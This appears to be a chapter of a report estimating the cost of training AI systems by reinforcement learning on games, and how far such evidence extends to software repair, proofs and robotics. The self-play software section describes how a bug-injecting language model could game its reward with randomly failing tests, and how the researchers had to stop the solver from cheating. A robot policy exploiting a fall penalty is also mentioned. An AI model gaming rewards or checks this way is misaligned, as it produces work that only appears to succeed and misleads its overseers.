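If a program can check whether an answer is right, the model can learn from the program's verdicts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. The reward, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) defines it, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Training tries to increase

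average reward − β × distance from the original model,

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed. The setting β controls how strongly training protects what the model already knew.

A common version of the method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the average. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer scores 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer scores 0.25 below it and becomes less likely. Many programs also rescale these differences. If all eight answers are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

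Pretraining helps because the model already answers some questions correctly by chance, which gives the training correct answers to reinforce. It doesn't help with a task the model never gets right. A random policy has the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

Retraining can require little hardware. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The model trained on one collection of questions, on a single machine with four GPUs. On seven tests, six of which it had never trained on, its share of exactly correct answers rose from 9% to between 27% and 31%, depending on the reward used in training.

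Rewarding the model only for exactly correct answers gave the worst results, even when the researchers counted only exactly correct answers. They suspect that differences between the model's answers to the same question, which GRPO depends on, explain this, but they did not prove it. They also tested only one model, with three runs per reward. Still, they seem right that a reward which works for a large model may need redesigning for a small one.

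Updating the model takes only part of the compute. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs that a checker could prove correct. Much of the compute went into generating several long answers to each problem and running the checker on them. The researchers had about eight A100 GPUs and could not use a much larger model.

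Larger projects need far more compute. OpenRSI, which builds tests for AI agents that develop other models, includes a task in which the agent improves a 122-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in five subject areas. One run takes 20,864 H100 GPU-hours, or about $63,000 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Zhou and colleagues' whole project on a 4-billion-parameter model cost $11,800.

#### Models pretrained on many games

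Pretraining on games could give a team a policy that can already move, aim and avoid enemies. *NitroGen* (2026) presents such a model, trained on 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. On games outside its training data, further training gave success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than training from scratch. A 52% increase would mean, for example, completing 38% of tasks instead of 25%.

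*Game2Player* (2026) instead starts from general models that can already read text and images, and trains them on gameplay. One test, GameWorld, has 170 tasks in 34 games, none of them in the training data. A model with 9 billion parameters completed 29% of the tasks. On average, it got 53% of the way through a task, over 20 percentage points farther than before the gameplay training. This is a clear improvement, but the model still failed most of the tasks, so it still needs training on each new game.

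Training on a narrow set of tasks can improve a model's performance on others. In *Odysseus* (2026), a model trained on five levels of Super Mario Land also improved on the game's other levels and on a different Mario game. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that a model got better at maths problems after training on simple games such as Snake.

*Game-TARS* (2025) has stronger results on unfamiliar games. Without further training, its model came close to human players or beat them in most of the browser games in one test. But the researchers paused these games while the model chose its moves, because the model was too slow to play in real time. A small network trained for one game, like the Generals.io agent, can be fast enough to play without pauses.

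#### What pretraining costs

These low prices leave out the pretraining. By the rules given earlier for estimating compute, learning from one token, a word or part of a word, takes a language model about 6 FLOP per weight. A hypothetical model with 4 billion weights that learns from 30 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is about two and a half times the estimate for AlphaStar. That much compute would take 500,000 chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and would cost $1.5 million. Adapting such a model costs about $12,000, less than a hundredth as much.

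Whether the larger sum matters depends on who is paying. For a team that downloads the model, it is zero. A developer that has to do its own pretraining needs enough objectives to spread the cost over. If pretraining costs P, adapting the model costs f per objective, and training a separate system from scratch costs s, pretraining pays for itself after

n = P / (s − f) objectives.

With P at $1.5 million, f at $10,000 and s at $110,000, that is 15 objectives. A forecaster who uses the price of adaptation should also check that there is a model that has already learned something relevant, and that its owner will let others train it.

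### Practice without changing the weights

People get better at a new board game by playing it a few times and thinking about what went wrong. A language model might improve in a similar way by taking notes and reading them before the next game. It would need no training run, and the same weights could be used for every objective.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) tests whether AI models improve with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The models received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map. They played the opening part of the game 10 or 30 times and could take notes. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so the models could experiment in the earlier ones.

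The score is the number of achievements out of 21. An expert human reached 20, and Epoch AI guessed that a newcomer would get 0 to 8 in their first game. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro probably started out better than many newcomers would, but showed no improvement over 30 games.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made basic mistakes. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. The models lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play, so their days lasted about 8 rounds instead of the expert's 15. They also tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst.

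The models could not make full use of good advice either. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's strategy guide, they gained only 2 to 3.5 achievements. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. The human comparison is based on one person's memory of their own play, and the testers acknowledged that the models might have learned more with a better setup.

Newer models soon overturned the main finding. In October, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's list of that researcher's reports. The testers have since banned the card. Under the current rules, a model plays eight practice games and two scored games, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*.

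Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten games. This ability was missing from the leading models in July and appeared within about five months, by early December.

Tests on simpler games support the same conclusion. ARC-AGI-3 consists of abstract puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model solved them in fewer actions than the human baseline, so by this measure it learned from less experience than people did.

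The software around the model made a large difference to its score. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 55 on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and almost 100 with the Provider Adapter setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 and 98, respectively. A team whose model seems unable to learn its game should try a different setup before paying for training.

Waiting for the next model may also help. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. They still win at most 20% at the hardest setting, so a team that needs expert play there would have to do more than switch models.

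## How far the cost of mastering the same game has fallen

A team that waits may get a better model to start from, and somebody else may also have found a way to train for its game with less compute. To measure that saving, a researcher has to compare an earlier system with a later one that plays the same game at least as well. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) made such comparisons for several tasks, calculating how much less compute a later system needed to reach the same performance.

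Their longest record comes from image recognition. In 2012, a network called AlexNet set a new standard for sorting photographs into categories. By 2019, a newer network could reach the same accuracy with one forty-fourth of the compute, so the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. The figure is measured in FLOP, so it excludes savings from cheaper chips. By the original version of Moore's law, a rule of thumb for hardware progress, chips improved about 11-fold over the same period.

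### Go and Dota

For Go, Hernandez and Brown compared AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero. They estimated that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also caught up with AlphaGo Zero after only 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps. The saving is therefore

4.4 × (700,000 / 390,000) = 7.9,

or about 8 times.

This calculation counts AlphaZero's compute only until it matched AlphaGo Zero, but it counts all of AlphaGo Zero's compute, including any used at the end when AlphaGo Zero was hardly improving. Hernandez and Brown show how much this can matter with AlexNet, which had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its training had stopped there, the reduction in training compute since 2012 would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

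The result for Go also depends on which version of AlphaGo Zero the calculation used. AlphaZero beat the three-day version 60–40, but it is unclear whether the 4.4 refers to that run or to the 40-day one, which played about six times as many games with a larger network. If the compute comes from the 40-day run and the level of play from the three-day one, most or all of the saving disappears.

The Dota 2 comparison is between OpenAI Five and Rerun, which used about a fifth of the compute. Part of OpenAI Five's extra compute went into adapting to changes in the game about every two weeks. However, Rerun became the better player, so it must have matched OpenAI Five's skill before the end of its run, with even less compute. Rerun also started with the finished network design, so the fivefold saving mostly reflects the benefit of knowing that design in advance.

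### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

KataGo allows a cleaner comparison because it was trained on V100 GPUs, as was Facebook's earlier program ELF OpenGo. Facebook used 2,000 of them for 13 to 14 days to train ELF OpenGo, which beat four top professionals 20–0. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo to play better than ELF OpenGo in 19 days on about 27.

- ELF OpenGo: 2,000 GPUs × 13.5 days = 27,000 GPU-days
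- KataGo: 27 GPUs × 19 days = 513 GPU-days

Training ELF OpenGo took about 53 times as many GPU-hours as training KataGo. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, ELF OpenGo's training would cost about $650,000 and KataGo's about $12,000. KataGo also played slightly better, winning 60% to 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo.

Wu ran ablations to find out where the saving in compute came from, training KataGo for about two days at a time with one technique removed and measuring how much longer it took to reach the same strength.

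| Technique | Where it applies | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Mix long searches with short ones | Any AlphaZero-style system | 1.37 times |
| Make the search try unlikely moves, then remove the bad ones from the training data | Any AlphaZero-style system | 1.25 times |
| Give the network a summary of the whole board at several stages of its calculation | Most board games | 1.60 times |
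| Train the network to predict the opponent's reply as well | Any AlphaZero-style system | 1.30 times |
| Train the network to predict the score and who will own each point | Go | 1.65 times |
| Add Go knowledge to the inputs and shorten the end of the game | Go | 1.55 times |

The first technique is to search longer on some moves than on others. AlphaZero's network needs many games to learn which positions win, because each game produces only one result. But it learns good moves only from long searches, which make each game use more compute. At the start of training, KataGo examined 600 positions on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on the moves with the longer search. It averaged 225 positions per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800, so it could play more than three times as many games with the same compute.

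Multiplied together, the savings from the four general techniques reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.6, and those from the two Go-specific ones by 2.6, for a total of 9.1. These techniques leave a further factor of five or six unexplained. Wu attributes some of it to better engineering and suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. The ablations also didn't cover KataGo's practice of training small networks first and switching to the full-sized one only after seven and a half days.

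Some of the Go-specific methods for saving compute could carry over to other games. When a program loses because it misjudged one corner of the board, the result alone doesn't show which corner it was. If the network also predicts who will own each point, the error appears at the points it misjudged. Wu suggests that other systems could benefit from predicting the parts that make up a result. A team with a new objective could try this, but it would have to work out what those parts are.

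### Superhuman Stratego for less than $8,000

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players learn the rank of an enemy piece only when it fights one of theirs. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash, which uses the R-NaD method mentioned earlier, did well on a public website in 2022, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it.

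*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego system. Ataraxos cost a small fraction of what DeepNash cost to train.

#### How Ataraxos learns and plays

Ataraxos has one network that arranges its pieces, one that moves them, and one that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The first two start from random weights and learn together through self-play, with the result of each game as the only reward.

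The move network learns with a version of PPO that has two penalties. Training tries to increase

J − 0.1 × D(new, old) − α × D(new, random),

where J is PPO's usual quantity and D measures how much two policies differ. The first penalty keeps each update small. The second pulls the policy towards a random player, which keeps its moves varied. In training round t, the strength of this pull is

α = 0.05 / t^0.3.

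It therefore falls from 0.05 in the first round to about 0.006 in round 1,000 and 0.002 in round 40,000, near the end of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, stays constant for about 2,300 rounds and then falls to a twentieth of its initial value by about round 35,000.

This schedule is meant to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors. A strong pull towards random play dampens the cycles, so the system can safely learn in large steps at first. The pull has to weaken later because a nearly random policy plays badly, and the steps have to shrink with it. When the researchers reduced the pull too slowly, the system stayed weak, but when they reduced it too fast, the system improved rapidly and then became predictable and stopped learning.

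Ataraxos also uses the shortcut described for Generals.io, training only on the quarter of moves with the most surprising results. This made each round about 2.5 times faster, and the system learned more from each game.

During play, Ataraxos searches, which is difficult in Stratego because the true position is unknown. The third network generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces. The program plays out 1,000 continuations from these arrangements, each 40 moves long, spread across its legal moves. It then uses the results to make one more training-style update, which applies only to the current decision. This takes about 1.3 seconds on one H100.

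The search raised the system's Elo rating from 2095 to 2218, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without search. The researchers caution that Elo is a flawed measure in Stratego. When they let the search depart freely from the trained policy, the rating fell to 1733, because the search had found moves that exploited quirks of its simulated opponent and didn't work against others.

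#### The match

Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues call the most decorated Stratego player of all time. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn about once in 4,000 matches.

The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer could look for weaknesses as the match went on. The researchers spread the match over three weeks, told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and paid him $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. These conditions favoured him, so they strengthen the result. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship, whereas DeepNash had won 19 of 28 at the 2023 event. Twenty games against one expert are still a much weaker test for hidden flaws than games against trained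 attackers like those that beat KataGo.

#### What the training cost

The self-play run used 16 H100s for a week, and the network that guesses hidden pieces used four H100s for four days:

16 × 168 hours + 4 × 96 hours = 3,072 GPU-hours.

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $7,680. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at less than $8,000 in 2025 prices.

They estimate that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. DeepMind reported using 1,024 TPU "nodes", and DeepNash's corresponding author recalled that training took two to three months on third-generation TPUs. By this estimate, Ataraxos's self-play run cost about 1/500 as much. It also used about 1/30 of the games and 1/100 of the training examples.

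The 1/500 figure is a ratio of dollar costs, so it includes the benefit of newer chips. The rough calculation below separates the sources of the saving, assuming that DeepNash trained for two and a half months and that both projects used the same share of their chips' peak speed.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper arithmetic: an H100 costs slightly more per hour than a third-generation TPU but is about eight times as fast | 6.5 |
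| Fewer games: 160 million instead of 5.5 billion | 34 |
| Less computing per game | 2.5 |
| All three together | about 550 |

Learning from fewer games therefore accounted for the largest part of the saving. The published figures don't show how much of the saving in computing per game came from the simulator, the networks or the rest of the code. Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to run on GPUs and process roughly 10 million moves a second. At that speed, one GPU could simulate the run's 208 billion moves in about six hours, so simulation took up little of the week of training.

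The largest uncertainty is the meaning of "node". The dollar estimate for DeepNash implies a price of about $2 per node-hour, which was Google's price for a single TPU chip in 2020. If a node was a device with four chips, as in the AlphaStar project, DeepNash cost about four times the estimate, and the cost has fallen by a factor closer to 2,000.

The $7,680 also leaves out experiments and labour. The researchers wrote special code for Stratego's rules against endless chasing. They also gave the move network 487 grids of information as input, including grids that record which pieces have threatened or retreated from an enemy piece. The learning method is general, but somebody who knew Stratego had to choose these inputs.

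#### The same method in other games

Sokota and colleagues applied the method to three other games. The costs in the table are based on assumed prices of $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1 an hour for an L40, a less powerful data-centre GPU.

| Game | GPU time for the final system | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | 3,072 H100-hours | $7,680 | Beat the most decorated player |
| Barrage Stratego | 1,200 H100-hours | $3,000 | Beat three of the top four players |
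| Dou dizhu | 224 H100-hours | $560 | Beat the two best earlier programs |
| Hanabi | 72 L40-hours for each number of players | $72 | Highest average scores so far |

Barrage is a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. Without search, the system won 50-game matches against the players ranked third and fourth in the world. It also beat Niemeijer, ranked first, by 26 wins to 21, but if the two were equally strong, the system would still do at least that well about 28% of the time. With search, it beat him by 31 wins to 14, and an equally strong player would do that well less than 1% of the time.

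In Hanabi, players cooperate to build stacks of cards but can see each other's hands and not their own. The two-player system got a perfect score in 77.5% of games and needed about a hundredth of the compute used for the previous best system. Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The researchers tested the dou dizhu system only against other programs, so $560 was enough to train the strongest known program, but it's unclear whether that program is superhuman.

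### Atari with less practice

Researchers who work on Atari games usually measure progress by how much experience a system needs. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned each game from 200 million frames. Fan (2021) calculates in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that this equals 38.5 days of continuous play.

Later systems scored higher but often used far more frames. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first to beat the standard human score on all 57 games. It needed 78 billion frames per game, or about 41 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called MEME that reached the same standard with 390 million frames per game, or 75 days of play.

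The 200-fold saving compares the games that took each system longest. The median saving per game was 35-fold, with a range from 9-fold in Road Runner to 721-fold in Skiing. Agent57 and MEME both train a family of policies that explore to different degrees. Agent57 used each stretch of play to train only the policy that had produced it, while MEME used it to train all of them. MEME also reused stored play more often and passed information about rare rewards back to earlier moves more quickly.

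The standard human score is well below what good players achieve, so the 200-fold saving applies to reaching a moderate standard on every game. Fan argues that systems should have to beat human world records before anyone calls them superhuman.

The choice of standard can also change which system looks better. Fan and Xiao (2022), in *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, report performance comparable to Agent57's with 500 times less experience. On a scale where the human score is 100%, their system's mean across the 57 games was 9,620%, compared with 4,766% for Agent57. But a few enormous scores can raise the mean, and their system's median was lower than Agent57's, at 1,146% compared with 1,933%.

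#### Learning in two hours

The test that gave Dreamer only about two hours of play per game is called Atari 100k. Researchers designed EfficientZero (2021), a successor to MuZero, and BBF (2023) to learn within the same limit.

The figures of 41 years and two hours are not directly comparable as measures of the experience needed, because Atari 100k usually covers 26 games instead of 57. Kapturowski and colleagues also point out that limiting a system to two hours of play encourages researchers to concentrate on games where exploration is easy, and probably prevents the system from learning anything useful in games like Montezuma's Revenge.

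*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) makes a fairer comparison, using published training curves to find how many frames each system needed to match an earlier system's median score across 57 games. Sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on which earlier system is the baseline, so the number of frames needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

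On simulated robots, the doubling times were 5 to 24 months when the system received exact positions and speeds, and 4 to 9 months when it had to learn from images. The image-based results covered only a few years, and many of the newer papers presented methods designed to reduce the experience needed, so the fastest rates are the least reliable.

#### Less experience can take more compute

A system can often learn from fewer frames if it trains on each one more times, uses a larger network or searches longer, but all of these add compute.

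Dorner describes an extreme case involving Rainbow, a successor to DQN. Researchers made it more than ten times as sample-efficient without changing the method, mainly by updating the network more often for each frame. One version used 32 times as much compute per frame. Training on a tenth of the frames with 32 times the compute for each takes 3.2 times as much compute in total. Most of the improvements Dorner studied added much less compute.

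Training on more experience can also take less wall-clock time. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames. MuZero used tens of TPUs in parallel to train on 20 billion frames, 100 times as many, in 12 hours.

Whether it is worth training on less experience therefore depends on how expensive or slow that experience is to collect. By 2019, researchers could train on a billion frames from a 3D maze simulator for $25, so using a tenth of the frames would have saved at most $22.50. A real robot producing 60 frames a second would need more than six months to collect a billion. For a robotics team, avoiding that wait would justify a large increase in compute.

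### Why annual rates mislead

Forecasters often convert reductions like these into yearly rates, which makes the results look comparable when they aren't. A k-fold reduction over y years gives a yearly factor of k^(1/y).

| Comparison | Saving | Time between the systems | Implied saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy | 44 times less compute | 7 years | 1.7 times |
| AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero | 8 times less compute | 1 year | 8 times |
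| OpenAI Five to Rerun | 5 times less compute | 2 months | 15,625 times |
| Agent57 to MEME | 200 times less experience | 2.5 years | 8 times |
| DeepNash to Ataraxos | 500 times less money | 3.3 years | 7 times |

The Dota rate, a fivefold reduction in two months, gives absurd results when extended to a year. Compute would fall by a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, and the network updates that took Rerun 150 petaflop-days would take about 35 minutes on one H100. OpenAI's engineers could make the fivefold saving only once, because after Rerun they already knew the final design. Hernandez and Brown describe their Go and Dota figures as short-term results from single research groups, which readers shouldn't compare directly with the image-recognition trend.

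Publication dates cause a similar problem for Go. The one-year gap in the table matches AlphaZero's journal article, but DeepMind released its first AlphaZero paper less than three months after its AlphaGo Zero paper. An eightfold reduction in compute every three months would be more than 4,000-fold in a year. KataGo's fiftyfold reduction can't be meaningfully converted to an annual rate, because the first version of its paper appeared in the same year as ELF OpenGo's.

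Dorner found that sample efficiency on one simulated walking task doubled every five months. Even a long, steady trend like this has to stop eventually, because at that rate a system would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years, which is almost certainly impossible.

The measured fall in cost also depends on the starting point. In a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply, the cost fell from $2,323 to $12.60 within about a year, a factor of 184. Dorner notes that another early entry cost only $1,113, which would make the factor 88.

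A yearly rate is most useful when it comes from many systems, built by different groups over several years and measured against one fixed standard. The AlexNet record and Dorner's Atari estimates come closest to this, and both imply that the resources needed for training fall by half in roughly a year, give or take a few months. The Stratego saving shows how much one good project can achieve, but it can't establish a yearly rate because the next such saving might take one year or ten.

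### Second attempts and missing failures

All of these savings come from projects that succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar projects failed. If ten teams tried to match DeepNash on a small budget and nine failed, the tenth would write a paper and most of the others wouldn't. A survey of published savings would then show how little the tenth team spent on training, even though a new team might be more like the other nine.

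The choice of games can also bias estimates of progress. Katja Grace studied several decades of progress in chess, Go and other computing problems, and found that better software had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Hernandez and Brown repeat Grace's warning that these estimates are probably optimistic, because people notice the problems where progress is fast, and problems that are easy to measure may also improve faster.

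Later teams can also use what the first team learned. Wu could borrow AlphaZero's network design and search, and Sokota and colleagues knew from DeepNash that self-play could produce a strong Stratego player. Comparisons of final training runs don't count the failed experiments that this knowledge prevents, so the resources needed for a whole project may have fallen by more than the training compute.

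Some of the fall in training requirements came from a change in researchers' goals. The developers of early Atari systems wanted high scores and had little reason to use fewer frames. Rainbow, an old method, became ten times as sample-efficient once somebody tuned it for that purpose. Much of this progress would have been there from the start if the original team had cared about sample efficiency.

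The published savings in compute may also be too small, because they are measured from the first system that reached a given level and leave out any progress that made that system possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that a scaled-up version of DQN might have needed at least a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go as well. Nobody ran that experiment, so the published figures don't include that saving. For an objective that no system has yet achieved, a new method could therefore reduce the compute needed by far more than the trends for familiar games would predict, but those trends don't show when somebody will find one.

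## How far the evidence carries beyond games

Figures for the work and compute used to train on games are a good guide to other objectives only if those objectives share the features that make games easy to train on. A game has exact rules, scores every attempt instantly, and allows unlimited practice without harm. Self-play also provides an opponent of matching strength. Outside games, a team usually has to spend work or compute on replacing these features, or do without them.

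When a task has exact rules, a team can write a simulator and test it. For a walking robot, a physics program can take the place of those rules. For a negotiation, the team might have a language model play the other party. This costs little, but the model may not behave as people do.

Instant scoring is often the most expensive feature of a game to replace. The Generals.io run simulated the equivalent of about 55 million full-length games, and the program scored them all for free. Paying experts $100 an hour to spend 15 minutes judging each one would have cost about $1.4 billion. Companies instead pay people to write tasks that a program can grade, which is why such tasks sell for $200 to $2,000 each.

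Whether an AI system can safely practice a task over and over depends on how much damage its mistakes do. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point to the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in April 2025, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He found AI tools for writing research reports more useful than online shopping agents, partly because a poor report does less damage than a wrong purchase. To avoid such damage, a team can replace real practice with simulation. It can also have a person approve each action, but practice then goes only as fast as that person can review the actions.

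An opponent of equal strength keeps the task from being too easy or too hard. Without one, someone has to order tasks by difficulty or train a second system to generate them.

| | Software repair | Robot walking | Legal or research work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes, a computer runs the code | Approximate physics | No |
| Instant scoring | Automatic tests, which can miss faults | Yes, in simulation | Expert opinion, or results months later |
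| Safe repetition | Yes, on an isolated computer | Only in simulation | Rarely |
| Suitable difficulty | A model that creates bugs | Gradually steeper slopes | Tasks that people choose |

### Problems that people can turn into games

Some problems that look nothing like games can be turned into games. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor used an AlphaZero-style system to look for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes 8 multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes 7. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

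AlphaTensor plays a one-player game on a three-dimensional grid of numbers that represents a matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when every number in the grid is zero. The player loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications scores best. For 4 × 4 matrices, the system found a method with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, and anyone can confirm with algebra that it works.

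DeepMind's AlphaProof treats mathematical proof in a similar way. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so the reward depends on whether the checker accepts the proof. For a hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variations and trains on them to improve its network before returning to the original, so each hard problem becomes a new objective with its own training run.

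At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. Lean's checker can confirm a proof of the translated problem, but it can't detect a mistake in the translation.

#### Self-play on software bugs

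Repairing software is closer to ordinary paid work. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model with 32 billion parameters practise on real software projects by playing both sides of a game in which one side breaks a program and the other fixes it.

1. As the injector, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and removes some code or restores an old version of it. It then weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the damage.
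2. A program checks that the bug is real. For example, some of the original tests must fail, and repairing any one of the damaged files must make at least one of them pass.
3. As the solver, the model sees which tests the injector removed or weakened and tries to repair the code, usually eight times. An attempt earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.
4. Some failed repairs become new bugs for the solver to fix.
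5. The results from both roles update the same network.

The injector's reward favours bugs that are hard but possible to fix. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the injector receives 1 − 1.8s when some attempts succeed and others fail. It receives −0.8 when all succeed or all fail, and −1 when the bug doesn't pass the checks. A bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.775, and one that it fixes four times earns 0.1. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward over eight attempts is

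1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸,

which is highest when p is about a quarter. In practice, this fine adjustment hardly mattered. An injector whose reward depended only on passing the checks trained the solver almost as well.

Training raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Scores on the first test typically vary by about 2 points at random, so that gain is well beyond chance. The self-taught model also did better throughout training than a copy trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

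Each run used 512 H100 GPUs, of which 448 generated attempts and 64 updated the network. Wei and colleagues report about 2.5 billion tokens of training but not how long it took. The updates needed about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, at 6 FLOP per weight per token, which would take 64 GPUs roughly five hours at 40% of their peak speed. Five hours on all 512 GPUs would cost about $8,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If generating the attempts stretched the run to a full day, it would cost about $37,000.

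These figures leave out the model's earlier training and the work of getting the software projects to run. The researchers also had to prevent cheating. They restored the original test files before scoring each repair, and deleted the project's history so that the solver couldn't look up the correct code.

#### Why more self-play may not help

In Go, one player's gain is the other's loss, so each side improves by exposing the other's mistakes. The bug-making game is different because the injector can earn its best reward without teaching the solver anything. For instance, it could add a test that fails at random three times in four. The solver would then succeed at the rate that earns the injector the most reward, regardless of how good its repairs were.

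Banning random tests wouldn't fully solve the problem. An injector could still adjust the difficulty by hiding one kind of bug in increasingly confusing code, or by stringing several medium-hard bugs together, without covering anything else. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bugs on varied real code and stopping before the injector has fully learned to exploit its reward. Their runs lasted only 150 updates. A team can't assume that ten times as much self-play would keep improving such a system the way it did in Hex.

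### Robots that learn to walk in eleven minutes

Training a robot in simulation now takes very little computing. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a four-legged robot to follow joystick commands using PPO, the same method as the Generals.io agent. They simulated 8,192 robots at once on a consumer RTX 4070 Ti graphics card. Training took 250 million steps and about 11 minutes, including three minutes to compile the code. At an assumed 30 cents an hour, that costs about six cents. Collecting the same amount of experience with one real robot would take 58 days of continuous walking, assuming 50 decisions a second.

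The simulator never matches the real world exactly, so the researchers used domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact set of them. They varied the lengths and weights of the robot's parts, the friction of the ground and, for one policy, its slope.

| Real-world test | Training | Falls in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Wet vinyl sheet | Varied robot, fixed friction | 3 |
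| Wet vinyl sheet | Varied robot and friction | 0 |
| Across a slope | No variation | 9 |
| Across a slope | Varied slopes | 0 |

The difference on wet vinyl could easily be luck. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would happen under the same policy about a fifth of the time. The difference on the slope is far too large to be luck. Even there, the policy trained on slopes didn't always do what its designers wanted. In some trials the robot stopped halfway and stood still, possibly because training had penalised falls and standing still avoided them.

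A policy with no domain randomisation also walked well on flat ground, so a simple simulation can be enough when real conditions are close to the simulated ones. Someone had to realise that slopes were missing from the simulation before the team could fix the failure on slopes by adding them, which lengthened training to about 15 minutes.

Testing on the real robot probably took much longer than training. Naik and colleagues ran about 100 measured trials to compare four policies. If each trial took five minutes, including resetting the robot, testing took more than eight hours, compared with less than an hour for training. They also started with a commercial robot and adapted existing simulation software and an existing reward, so their 11 minutes cover only the last step of a long process.

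A similar method can fail on a real robot. Spraggett (2023), in *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills*, used PPO with domain randomisation and 4,096 parallel simulated robots to train a 50-centimetre humanoid to kick, walk and jump. The policies beat earlier methods in simulation, but none transferred successfully to the real robot. The robot was a student team's own design with 3D-printed parts, and a humanoid is harder to balance than a four-legged machine. Either could explain the failure, as could software improvements in the three years between the two projects.

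The work and compute needed for transfer therefore depend mostly on how well a team can simulate the machine and its surroundings. Walking involves rigid parts and hard ground, which physics programs simulate well. Naik and colleagues note that soft objects are harder to simulate, so a robot that picks fruit may need much more practice on real fruit.

### Work whose results are slow or hard to judge

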